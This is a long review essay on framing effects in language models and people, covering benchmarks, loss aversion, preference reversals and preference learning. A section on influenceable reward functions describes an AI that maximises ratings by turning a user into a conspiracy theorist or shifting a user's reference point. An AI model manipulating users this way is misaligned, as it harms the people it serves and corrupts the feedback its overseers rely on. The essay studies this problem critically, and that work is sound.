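The two studies also appear to measure different things. Ge and colleagues count a model as consistent if it picks an option among gains as often as it rejects that option among losses. This measure makes sense if the prizes have become losses of the same size, but that changes the outcomes. Someone who takes the sure thing among gains and gambles among losses, as prospect theory predicts, would then count as perfectly consistent. That may be why people scored as much less sensitive to framing than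 the conversational models, which surprised Ge and colleagues. Their finding is good evidence that reasoning models calculate, but weaker evidence that these models ignore equivalent rewordings.

*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) found large effects in reasoning models too. Payne gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended thinking, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro stories that each offered three options of equal expected value. In a story about a championship game, the models chose the most aggressive tactic 86% of the time when their team was behind and about 1% of the time when the score was level. The effect reversed in a story about changing careers, where the models chose the safest option 87% of the time under the loss version and 42% under the gain version. A story about a business merger showed little effect. When Payne presented the same kinds of choice to GPT-4o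 and o3 in purely mathematical terms, the pattern that prospect theory predicts disappeared.

Payne concludes that the models learned human attitudes to risk from the language of each kind of story. His results fit that view, but the paired stories describe different situations. The losing team was 15 points behind with two minutes to play, so its coach had more reason to gamble than a coach whose team was level.

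These tests don't include the strongest models available in late 2026, and the newer models they do include don't always do better than older ones. In FRAMEBENCH-HPS, GPT-5 changed its advice about half as often as GPT-4o-mini, but slightly more often than GPT-4.1-mini. Without cards, GPT-4.1 had a larger gap than the older GPT-4o.

### Are models loss-averse?

Models seem to match people better on caution than on loss aversion. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), most models preferred a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value, taking the gamble 11% to 38% of the time. But their estimated loss aversion coefficient (λ) ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2 in people.

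The $110/$100 bet is attractive only when λ is below 1.1. Estimates of λ for GPT-5 nano range from 1.005 to 1.04, which implies that it would accept the bet. Estimates for Kimi K2.5 range from 1.07 to 1.28, so it could accept or decline. An assistant that recommended whatever it would choose might therefore advise many loss-averse users to take a bet they would dislike.

A model's loss aversion may also depend on the text it has just been given. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 the abstracts of three meta-analyses, including the one by Brown and colleagues, and then offered them gambles with a gain and a loss. The papers' estimates of λ ranged from 1.07 to 1.96. The models showed more loss aversion when the abstract reported more of it, even though the papers treat it as a bias.

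Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that research on biases can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The result of this experiment is less surprising because they told the models to answer using only the text provided. A model that imitated the people in the abstract may just have been following instructions. Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They invented two currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tana, and told the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone would prefer the larger sum, so this preference isn't evidence that people like Tenits more. The models still favored Tenits in their own choices.

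### Shopping and voting

When an assistant shops for someone, the seller can choose the frame. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured what that choice is worth. They showed models two closely matched products, one with the sentence "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it," then raised the price of the first until the model recommended it only half the time.

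For GPT-4o, that point came at a 22.3% higher price for headphones, or about $29 on a $130 pair. For coffee machines, it was above the test's 26% limit. The headphone premium was 9.3% for Claude Haiku, 7.6% for Claude Sonnet, 1.6% for GPT-4o mini and zero for both Llama-3.3-70B and Jev. Buecheler and colleagues warn against treating these figures as exact, because they used only six pairs of headphones and rewording the task changed some premiums by up to 8 points.

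Both sentences appeared in the same prompt, so GPT-4o had enough information to work out that the return rates were equal. But restating a percentage as a fraction had no effect on it, and neither did putting a rating on a different scale. It seems to handle a change in number format much better than a switch from describing a good outcome to describing a bad one.

The largest shifts come from a voting problem in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026). Models chose between option A, which is always safe, and option B, which is fatal unless enough people choose it. One wording stressed that a person who chooses A will survive, and the other that everyone survives if most people choose B. The second wording raised the share choosing B by 90 percentage points among Claude models, 65 among GPT models and 18 among Grok models, although each model answered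 each version only five times.

Some of this may be sensible, because the best choice depends on what other people will do, and they are presumably reading the same words. If the wording draws attention to B, more of them may choose it, which makes B safer. That reason doesn't apply to headphones, because a return rate doesn't depend on how anyone reacts to the wording.

### When a model rewords a source

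In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured how often models change a source's tone when they summarize it. They had GPT-3.5-turbo, two small Llama models and Phi-3-mini summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini then labeled every source and every summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases.

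Most changes were to or from neutral, and switches between positive and negative were rare. Negative interviews often became neutral, and so did positive reviews, especially with Phi-3-mini. A neutral summary can still matter to a reader comparing products, as the flat descriptions of rival books in Salvi and colleagues' experiment suggest. About 6% of summaries also leaned noticeably toward the beginning of the source, so a summary of a review that opens with praise and ends with complaints could underplay the complaints.

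The 21.86% is a rough measure of framing. Some of the changes may be labeling errors, since a borderline text can get a different label when only its length changes. Sentiment also does not separate emphasis framing from equivalence framing, and Alessa and colleagues did not count how often a model turned a death rate into a survival rate. The models they tested are small or old, and stronger ones may follow a source more closely.

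The researchers tried 18 ways of reducing these and other problems, including one that makes negative words less likely as the model writes. This might reduce one kind of error, but it risks another, because an accurate summary of a scathing review needs negative words.

### Reducing the sensitivity

An instruction to ignore the frame removed about a third of the disagreement in FRAMEBENCH-HPS. Instructions may be less effective against other kinds of framing. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces FRAGILE, a benchmark built from moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. It mostly tests emphasis framing. One version of a problem highlights particular values, another contrasts short-term with long-term results, and a third describes one option more vividly.

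These frames changed the decisions of three small open models 28.6% of the time on average. Paraphrases with no deliberate frame changed them about 18% of the time, so a large part of the instability had little to do with framing. Vivid descriptions had no more effect than paraphrases. Highlighting values had the most effect, but some of those rewrites changed the meaning as well as the emphasis. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate", which doesn't tell the reader that the post was harmful.

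Simple prompts and existing methods of adjusting a model's internal activity did not help, and some made the models more sensitive. Hwang and colleagues then developed VALIGN, which gives the model a stable statement of values, pushes its internal activity toward decisions that fit those values, and removes patterns of activity associated with time and vividness. VALIGN consistently reduced the number of changed decisions, but it requires access to the model's internal activity, so a company that rents a closed model could not use it. Canonicalization needs no such access, but it can only standardize probabilities, and there is no equally simple way to standardize which values a story brings to mind.

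*DeFrame* (2026) presents a related method designed to make models respond more fairly and consistently when questions about social groups come in positive and negative versions. Zhang and colleagues also cite work by Hejabi and colleagues on training models directly to withstand changes in a prompt. Such training could also teach a model to ignore wording that matters.

### Does consistent advice mean good advice?

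A model that answered "uncertain" to everything would score perfectly on FRAMEBENCH-HPS. For many of the questions, that answer might be reasonable. The woman with $20,000 in savings doesn't say how much she could gain from the startup or how badly she would need the money if it failed, so no recommendation is clearly right. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that advice can be stable and still be inappropriate.

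A user's wording can also reveal how she feels. Someone who writes that a treatment has a 40% chance of not working may be afraid of it. A good adviser would notice and ask. The models in the benchmark could not ask, because they had to answer at once in a fixed format. Still, it is hard to defend changing an answer from "uncertain" to "no" because of a guess about her feelings, particularly if the explanation never mentions them.

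When a question has a right answer, it is a mistake for a model to change its answer because the framing changed. *FramingQA* (2026) tested open models of up to 70 billion parameters on law, medicine, finance and instructions for simulated robots. Models could answer a question correctly under one framing and incorrectly under another, so a developer who looked only at average accuracy would miss that a model with a moderate score had almost no consistency.

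Second-price auctions also have a right answer. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested several frames on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, with items worth up to $49.

| Description of the payoffs | Average bid relative to value |
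|---|---|
| Standard rules | $2.67 too low |
| All outcomes as gains | $2.51 too low |
| Outcomes as losses from a starting sum | $3.44 too low |
| Payment as a deduction from an endowment | $3.40 too low |
| Comparison of buying and selling prices | $2.17 too low |

No frame helped all four models, and the differences are small enough that some may be chance. In a second task, ranking schools, most frames made the models' answers worse. The frame comparing buying and selling prices, which had seemed the most helpful in the auction, roughly tripled the errors. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, came closer to the best strategy without any help.

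Explaining the rule helped the older models more. When Zhu and colleagues told them that a bid determines whether they win but not what they pay, the average size of their errors fell from $3.20 to $1.95.

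## Is there a preference that does not depend on the frame?

In the disease problem, 72% of students chose the certain program when outcomes were described as lives saved, but only 22% when they were described as deaths. An adviser who wanted to give the students what they preferred would have to know which wording revealed their preference, or whether they had one at all.

*The Construction of Preference*, by the psychologist Slovic, introduces the problem with a joke about baseball umpires. One umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them, which fits the view that people have real preferences and report them with some distortion. Another says, "They ain't nothing till I call them," which fits the view that people form their preferences when someone asks. Some economists avoid the dispute by relying only on choices that stay the same in every frame.

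### Preferences made on the spot

Slovic's main evidence is the preference reversal, in which a person chooses one option but puts a higher price on the other. He and Sarah Lichtenstein found many reversals among gamblers at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, who played with chips worth 25 cents. In one pair of bets, the safer bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average, and gamblers chose them about equally often. But 87% of those who chose the safer bet asked a higher price for the riskier one.

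A person who prefers the safer of two bets but puts a higher price on the riskier one will lose money if she acts on both answers. An experimenter can sell her the riskier bet at her high price, swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back at her lower price.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding. They tested 13 objections, including that people behave oddly around psychologists, and the reversals persisted. Later work by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman traced about 90% of reversals to the difference between choosing and pricing. Most often, people overpriced the riskier bet, probably because a question about dollars draws attention to the dollar prizes. When the prizes were instead ones like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

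Preference reversals, like framing effects, cast doubt on the assumption that people have stable preferences. Someone with a stable preference should rank the options the same way whether pricing them or choosing between them. A reversal is not strictly a framing effect, though, because pricing and choosing are different questions.

Two later experiments did eliminate preference reversals by having people trade repeatedly in markets with feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The participants may have discovered what they really wanted. But any consistent set of answers would have avoided the penalties, so they may just have settled on one.

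Simon et al. (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision and then returned to their starting point, within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. They conclude that people construct preferences for the decision at hand. But the return also counts against the idea that people have no lasting preferences beneath the constructed ones. It's still possible that people construct the starting preferences too, in much the same way each time.

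The economist Bernheim defended a version of this view in 2016. At a given moment, he writes, he may be worried about money, pleased with a good wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, without any overall sense of how well off he is. He adds these things up only when a question or a choice requires it, and the weight he gives each one may depend on the context. He therefore calls true preferences "fictions", though he expects people to be fairly consistent because they add things up in similar ways each time.

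This seems the most plausible form of the constructed view. It explains why wording can reverse a choice between two programs that each have some advantage. It also allows for choices that hardly anyone would reverse, such as the one between Tversky and Kahneman's combined gambles.

### A true preference that frames distort

Many economists still assume that each person has a stable preference and that frames cause mistakes in acting on it. *Behavioral Public Economics* (Bernheim and Taubinsky, 2018) explains the method that follows from this assumption, which is to work backward from people's choices to their preferences. This requires knowing enough about how preferences turn into choices.

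*Informational Requirements of Nudging* (Benkert and Netzer, 2015) shows how much inferring a person's preferences from her choices depends on knowing her habits. Suppose a shopper ranks four products c, a, b, d, from best to worst. She is satisfied with either of her top two and takes whichever she sees first, so she picks a from an alphabetical list and c from a reversed one. An observer who knows her habit can work out that a and c are her top two, but can never learn which she prefers, because her choice between them always depends on the order of the list.

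Suppose another shopper has the same ranking but always picks the best available product on the first page of search results, turning to the second page only if everything on the first is sold out. When the first page shows a and b, his choices as products sell out reveal that he prefers a to b and c to d. When it shows a and d, they reveal that he prefers a to d and c to b. Together, these choices tell the observer that a and c are his top two, so both can go on the first page. With some other habits, finding the best frame for four products can require observing a person under 23 different frames.

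Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, need less knowledge of habits because they study groups. In their example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. The method makes four assumptions:

- What people prefer does not depend on the frame.
- Which frame people see is unrelated to how they would choose, as when a researcher assigns frames at random.
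- People who would choose the same option in both frames prefer that option.
- The frame moves everyone it affects in the same direction.

Under these assumptions, anyone who chooses against the frame reveals a preference. The 40% who opted in would also have shared their data under the other policy, so they prefer sharing. The 35% who opted out prefer privacy. The remaining 25% would have kept either default. The table shows the same reasoning applied to the disease problem, assuming that the two groups of students were alike.

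| | Sharing data | Certain program in the disease problem |
|---|---|---|
| Choose it in both frames | 40% | 22% |
| Reject it in both frames | 35% | 28% |
| Follow the frame | 25% | 50% |
| Prefer it, among consistent people | 53% | 44% |
| Prefer it, among everyone | 40–65% | 22–72% |

The range in the last row is wide because the method can't identify the preferences of people who follow the frame. It would be risky to assume that they want the same things as the consistent people. In data on workplace pensions, Goldin and Reck found that employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they wanted to enroll. They suggest adjusting for observable differences between the groups, or using something like time pressure that changes how easily a frame influences people without changing what they want.

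The other assumptions can fail too. Some people might make the same mistake in both frames. And if a frame moves people in different directions, a majority can choose x in both frames even though most people prefer y. Suppose 20% of people always choose x, 40% choose it only in the first frame and the other 40% only in the second. Then 60% choose x in each frame, but the 80% who switch might all prefer y.

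The economist Robert Sugden objects to the whole approach because, he argues, it imagines a rational self inside each person, whose preferences would emerge if psychology did not interfere. In an example he developed with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, a cafeteria customer takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. Even with perfect attention, memory and reasoning, he might still prefer whichever he saw first, and he could not use logic to determine which preference was the real one. Dold and Schubert (2018) also reject a divided picture of the person, and replace it with a single self that keeps learning new preferences and reflecting on them.

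Sugden's objection is weaker when a mistake has an ordinary explanation. The shopper who never turned to the second page missed a product he would have liked, and he would probably say so if someone showed it to him. The objection is much stronger for the disease problem, where a student can know every figure and still lean toward a different option under each wording. An economist who calls one of these leanings a mistake needs a reason beyond the fact that they conflict.

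### Choices that hold in every frame

A more cautious approach is to defer to people only where their choices agree. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, describe a choice by both the set of options, A, and the frame, f. They write c(A, f) for the option the person picks. She then ranks x above y if

c({x, y}, f) = x for every frame f.

Salant and Rubinstein developed this relation to describe behavior. They have reservations about treating it as a measure of well-being, which they regard as separate from choice in principle.

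Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, use a relation of this kind to judge what is better for a person. In their definition, she unambiguously chooses x over y, written x P* y, if she never chooses y when x is available, in any frame that counts and from any set of options, including sets of more than two.

Suppose a person takes strawberry jam whenever the shop offers only one other flavor, but leaves with nothing when it offers thirty. Her choices don't consistently rank strawberry jam above or below leaving with nothing. Bernheim and Rangel accept as reasonable both the judgment that leaving with nothing is best for her, because she chose it from the full range, and the judgment that jam is best, because she chose it when the decision was easier.

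"Beyond Revealed Preference" proves that the relation P* has no cycles, so an adviser who follows it can't lead someone through a series of "improvements" back to where she started. P* also never overrules a choice the person made in a frame that counts. Among all criteria with this second property, it ranks the most pairs of options.

The person declines the $110/$100 bet from W but accepts it from W − 100 and W + 110. Neither action is unambiguously better, so the criterion does not rank them.

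It does give answers for other bets. If the possible loss stays at $100, she accepts any bet that could win her more than $200 and declines any that could win her less than $100, whichever of the three kinds of reference point she uses. Her choice depends on the frame only between these amounts. Bernheim recommends accepting such partial conclusions. If someone would sell an object for $3 in one frame and $5 in another, he would conclude only that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to her.

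### When the criterion gives no answer

Benkert and Netzer point out that this criterion can't help an adviser choose between two ways of describing the same options when the description changes what a person chooses. Suppose a person chooses x in one frame and y in the other. These two choices prevent P* from ranking x and y, so the adviser can't say that either frame led to a better choice. If the person chooses the same option in both frames, the adviser doesn't need to know which frame is better.

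Finding more frames can't solve the problem, because each new frame is another chance for choices to conflict. Bernheim and Rangel suggest leaving out some choices, particularly those in which a person misunderstood the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look only left before stepping into the road, even though they know traffic comes from the right, and this isn't evidence that they want to be hit by a car.

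The same reasoning supports disregarding the choices that Tversky and Kahneman's participants made when they saw two gambles separately, since they evidently didn't notice how the two choices combined. It also applies to the $110/$100 bet if an assistant leads the person to believe that her $100 is gone whether or not she plays. But if she knows that declining would leave her with the $100 and merely thinks of it as spent, she has understood the options correctly, and an adviser would need some other reason to disregard her choice.

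An adviser might ask a client which frame she wants to use. Bernheim and Rangel reply that this is one more choice, which the adviser would have to present in some way, and her answer could depend on the presentation. Giving that answer priority over her other choices requires a further judgment, and asking her about that judgment would raise the same problem again, without end. Asking may still be courteous, but it doesn't prove that the frame she picks reveals what is best for her.

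### Weighing frames as a planner weighs people

In *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Naik and Reck (2024) propose weighing frames against each other the way a government planner weighs people's interests. Few policies benefit everyone, so the planner usually has to weigh one person's gains against another's losses.

They assume that a person's choices are consistent within each frame and that one frame, the normative frame, shows what is best for her. The adviser doesn't know which frame this is. If ψ(θ) is the probability that frame θ is the normative one, and u(x, θ) is the value of option x in that frame, the adviser should choose the option with the highest

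w(x) = Σ ψ(θ)u(x, θ).

We can apply this to the $110/$100 bet by finding, for each frame, the certain change in wealth that would be as good as the bet.

| If this is the normative frame | The bet is as good as |
|---|---|
| W | Losing $22.50 |
| W − 100 | Gaining $5 |
| W + 110 | Gaining $5 |

Declining leaves her wealth unchanged, so it is worth zero in every row. If the adviser thinks the three frames are equally likely to be normative, the bet is worth about −$4.17, and she should decline. Betting is better only if the adviser gives W a probability below about 18%.

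When an adviser cannot settle on one set of probabilities, Naik and Reck propose considering every plausible set and choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. The adviser would then recommend declining the bet if even one plausible set gave W more than 18%. They also allow for an adviser who dislikes options whose value differs between frames, and this dislike also counts against the bet. They apply the same approach to choosing the best reference point, which matters when choosing a default frame.

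These calculations treat a dollar as worth the same in every frame. But measured from W + 110, each dollar reduces a loss and so counts double. If we use prospect theory's values instead of dollars, the threshold falls to between 10% and 18%, depending on how the adviser divides the remaining probability between the other two frames. Naik and Reck acknowledge that they have not solved the problem of how to compare values across frames, which also arises when planners compare one person's welfare with another's.

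It is harder to say where the probabilities come from. If people construct their preferences, there may be no fact about which frame is normative, and so nothing for the probabilities to describe. Naik and Reck respond that assuming an unknown normative frame at least helps people see what they disagree about. For example, two advisers who differ over the bet can discover that one gives W a weight of 10% and the other 40%. The weights are useful for this, but they are then the advisers' own value judgments, not estimates of anything about her.

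One could look for a frame that deserves most of the weight. *Minimal Frames and Transparent Frames for Risk, Time, and Uncertainty* (Leland, Schneider and Wilcox) formally defines a "transparent" presentation of a gamble and shows that each problem has only one. This definition would stop an adviser from calling whichever wording is convenient "transparent". But it doesn't show that people choose what is best for them when they see the transparent presentation, and how someone thinks about the $100 may not depend on the layout of the gamble.

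### Does the choice of wording carry information?

All these approaches assume that a frame has no bearing on which option is better. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie challenge this assumption, arguing that a speaker's choice between two logically equivalent wordings can still give the listener information.

In one demonstration, a person pours half the water from a full cup into an empty one, leaving both half full. When asked for the half-empty cup, people tend to pick the one that used to be full. A listener who hears "half empty" can therefore guess that the cup once held more. Similarly, a surgeon who says that 10% of patients die may consider the operation dangerous, so a patient who becomes more cautious on hearing this may be reading the surgeon correctly.

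Defenders of the formal theories can reply that a wording isn't a frame in their sense if it conveys relevant information. Salant and Rubinstein exclude anything relevant to a rational assessment of the options, and Benkert and Netzer exclude descriptions that provide new information. With these exclusions the theories still hold, but they apply to fewer cases than their examples suggest. Finding that people choose differently under two equivalent wordings does not by itself show that anyone made a mistake.

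Information leakage probably explains some framing effects better than others. It explains the "20% fat" effect well, since a seller who was proud of the beef would be more likely to say "80% lean". It could also explain part of the disease problem, since a speaker who describes a program by its deaths may seem to be arguing against it. It explains the $110/$100 bet less well, because someone who thinks of the $100 as already spent learns nothing new about the odds or the prizes. Researchers could separate information leakage from other explanations by telling people that a coin toss chose the wording. Any effect that remained would be hard to explain as a sensible inference about the speaker.

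With an AI assistant, the inference may be wrong even where it would be reasonable with a person. An assistant's wording can come from a template, from the document it is summarizing or from the user's own question. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, probability canonicalization always put the good outcome first. A user who took that order as a sign of optimism would be mistaken, although the same guess about a surgeon might be correct.

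### Can it be rational to respond to a frame?

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and argues that people can rationally prefer an option under one description and reject it under another, even when they know that both describe the same thing. His best-known example is Agamemnon, the Greek king who must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon would rather follow the will of the goddess Artemis than fail his people, but he would rather fail his people than murder his daughter, even though he knows that following Artemis and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez argues that each description brings out something that matters, and that a person who saw only one of them would understand the situation less well.

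One reply to Bermúdez is that Agamemnon's case is emphasis framing, and few people would call it irrational to be moved by both loyalty and love. It is harder to name a value that is present in a 90% survival rate but not in a 10% death rate. Seeing the sacrifice in two ways also doesn't tell Agamemnon what to do. Bermúdez's argument gives an adviser a reason to offer more than one description when a choice involves conflicting values, but it gives much less support to choices that depend on which of two equivalent percentages a person happened to read.

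Reference points raise a different difficulty because they can affect how an outcome feels as well as which option a person chooses. Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating frames from outcomes by asking whether a condition would still matter if someone else made the choice. A car's color matters to the person receiving it whoever picks the car, so color is part of the outcome. The order of a list matters only to the person choosing from it, so it can count as a frame. An expectation may not count as one, because a person who had been hoping for the $110 would still be disappointed to lose the $110/$100 bet if a friend had placed it for her.

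In *Decisions with Endogenous Frames*, Dalton and Ghosal (2011) argue that frames, which they define broadly to include reference points, moods and aspirations, matter for welfare. They point out that people's actions help shape these frames, so Dalton and Ghosal judge an action together with the frame it produces. A rational person considers how her actions will affect her frame, while a less rational one treats her present frame as fixed and does whatever seems best within it.

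In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, the person considering the $110/$100 bet prefers whatever she already expects to do, so the Bernheim–Rangel criterion can't rank the two actions if both choices count. Dalton and Ghosal evaluate each action together with the expectation that goes with it, so their approach favors declining, which is also the preferred personal equilibrium.

This answer depends on comparing how satisfied she would be in two frames of mind. Dalton and Ghosal assume that she can make this comparison herself. An adviser who sees only her choices can't check it, because she makes each choice in one frame of mind or the other.

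## What can an AI learn from choices it has framed?

An assistant could learn what a user wants from what she chooses. In preference learning, a system records people's choices and infers the values that best explain them, given an assumed model of how people choose. If that model leaves out something that affects choices, such as how the options are worded, the system can attribute its effect to people's values.

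Developers commonly train chatbots with a form of preference learning called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chatbot learns to write answers that score well with the second model. The usual assumption is that people's choices depend only on the difference between two scores, or rewards:

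P(choosing 1 over 2) = 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

If the rewards differ by 1, people choose the better option about 73% of the time.

Suppose a system applied this formula to the disease problem without recording the wording. It would infer from the students who read "saved" that the certain program's reward is 0.94 higher than the gamble's, and from those who read "die" that it is 1.27 lower. If it pooled equal numbers from both groups, it would conclude that people are almost indifferent, which is true of neither group.

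### One acceptance, many explanations

Suppose a user accepts the $110/$100 bet. A learner that assumes she judged it from her current wealth, W, infers that her λ is at most 1.1. But if the assistant had persuaded her to think of the $100 as already spent, her reference point was W − 100. Neither outcome would then count as a loss, so she would accept the bet regardless of her λ, and her choice would be just as consistent with a λ of 2.

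The wording may also move her reference point only part of the way, to W − d. If value is linear in gains and in losses, she then accepts if λ ≤ (110 − d)/(100 − d).

| Reference point | What acceptance shows |
|---|---|
| W | λ is at most 1.1 |
| W − 50 | λ is at most 1.2 |
| W − 90 | λ is at most 2 |
| W − 95 | λ is at most 3 |
| W − 100 | Nothing about λ |

More choices in the same frame can make a learner more confident in a wrong estimate. Suppose the assistant offers her many even-chance bets and always describes the possible loss as already spent. She accepts any bet that could win her more than it could lose her. Under W, she would demand a prize λ times as large as the possible loss, so a learner that assumes W estimates that λ = 1. Each new choice fits this estimate, so the learner becomes more confident and wrongly predicts that she would accept the $110/$100 bet in plain wording.

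A learner can also make the opposite mistake. If a user's reference point is W − 100, diminishing sensitivity alone can make her decline the bet. A learner that assumes her reference point is W would then take her refusal as a sign of loss aversion.

Even if her reference point stays at W − 100 for every bet, an AI can't use choices in one frame to tell loss aversion from ordinary utility. Someone who needs all but $100 of her money for rent also has reason to care more about each dollar below W − 100. Her choices could look exactly like those of a loss-averse person who counts the $100 as spent.

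Economists have reached similar conclusions with models in which the reference point influences which options people notice. *Reference Dependence and Random Attention* (2021) shows that choices can reveal part of a person's ranking even if the reference point is hidden, as long as it is fixed. If the reference point is hidden and varies freely, any pattern of choices fits the model. *Random Attention and Unobserved Reference Alternatives* (2024) gives an example with three options in which the same choice frequencies fit more than one ranking.

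### What varied wording adds

An assistant could vary its wording at random and record which version each user saw. If a user declined the $110/$100 bet in plain wording but accepted it when the assistant described the $100 as already spent, her rent couldn't explain the difference, because the final amounts are the same in both versions.

The learner would find out more by varying the prize. With plain wording, a user with λ = 2 needs a prize of at least $200 to risk $100, but with the other wording she needs only $100. If the learner assumes that plain wording leaves her reference point at W, it can infer from the first figure that λ = 2, and from the second that the other wording moved her reference point by $100.

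That assumption may be wrong. She might already have expected to play, or she might have lost money that morning. The assistant could ask her whether losing would feel like losing $100 or like losing nothing. Her answer would be useful evidence, but the question itself also frames the choice.

### Values or mistakes?

Even if an AI could predict what a user would choose under every wording, it could not tell from her behavior alone which choices were mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function, R, which describes what she wants, and a planner, p, which turns her wants into actions and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, p(R). For every possible R, some planner would produce exactly that behavior, so behavior alone can't rule out any account of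 what she wants.

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help an AI infer from a person's choices what she wants. One of the simplest accounts of any person is that she wants nothing and follows fixed rules. Another is that she wants to do whatever she is doing. Every sensible account also has an opposite of about the same complexity, in which she wants the reverse and plans so badly that she never gets it.

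Three different accounts predict the choices of the user who declines the bet in plain wording and accepts it in the other version. She may want to avoid losses, and the second wording misled her. She may want to take favorable bets, and fear stopped her the first time. Or she may want to lose money but be bad at choosing bets that would achieve this.

A learner can't reject the third account without what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which it can't get from behavior. They point out that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions. Almost everyone would reject the third account, but people disagree about the first two, as the debate over whether a true preference exists shows.

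The argument about simplicity is less secure than the rest because it depends on which programming language is used to measure how simple an explanation is. The basic result, that every R fits with some planner, doesn't depend on that choice.

### When the record trains the assistant

The problem gets worse when an assistant learns from choices that its own wording influenced. Suppose it describes the $100 as already spent, the user accepts the bet, and the assistant records that she isn't loss-averse. It has no reason to draw her attention to possible losses, so it keeps the same wording, and she accepts the next bet too. Its predictions are right each time, so its mistake would show up only if the wording changed.

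Training can also reward an assistant directly for changing how people judge things. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose ratings of the AI's actions depend on their "cognitive state", including preferences, beliefs and emotions, which those actions can change. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the total of Bob's ratings will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

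A reference point can work the same way. If the user declines the $110/$100 bet, she values the result at 0 if her reference point is W and at 100 if it is W − 100, though she has the same money either way. An assistant rewarded for how good the results feel to her could raise its score by lowering her reference point.

Limiting how far ahead a system plans removes some kinds of influence, but a frame can take effect within a single message. Planning further ahead helps when the harm appears later, as when clickbait gradually makes users trust a site less. But it can also favor slow forms of influence.

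Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI whose user can change, and find problems with all of them.

| Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores what they wanted earlier |
| The person at the start | Can lock in early views |
| The person as they would have been without the AI | Gives up on helping them improve their views |
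| The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | May prevent the AI from doing much |
| The person now, with no planning ahead | Still allows quick influence |
| The person in one state chosen as correct | Somebody must choose the state |
| The person in every state they could reach | May allow only inaction |

The paper compares ordinary RLHF to the second objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when flattery or a confident tone may already have affected them.

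The last objective allows an AI to influence someone only if the result is at least as good as inaction when judged from every state they could be in. Persuading the user to take the $110/$100 bet fails this test because the bet is worse than declining when judged from W. But the test uses inaction as its baseline, and an assistant that has to describe the bet doesn't have that option.

Carroll and colleagues' examples are small and invented. They show which behavior an objective rewards, but not how often real systems learn it.

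### What raters' answers contain

Inconsistent answers are common in the data that developers use for training. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from two public datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' answers, and one rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the two prompts in each of three pairs made the same request in different words, yet 16.7% of the time a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request that used different technical terms.

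Framing may not have caused all of the 16.7%. Nobody rated the same PluriHarms prompt twice, so some of the differences may be the kind of inconsistency seen in the "Hello" ratings. The paired prompts also weren't always equivalent. In a pair about finding weaknesses in software, only one prompt specified that the researcher would not exploit them.

In a survey of only 15 people, Ghafouri and colleagues also varied the wording of two harm questions. Average scores for the two wordings differed by 17.7 points across the questions, and the difference was statistically significant for one question. They also report that only about 13% of participants, or two people, changed a score by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with such a large average difference.

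Removing the least consistent PluriHarms raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that inconsistency makes the data too permissive. But raters who score nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent, which may explain part of the gap. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better model.

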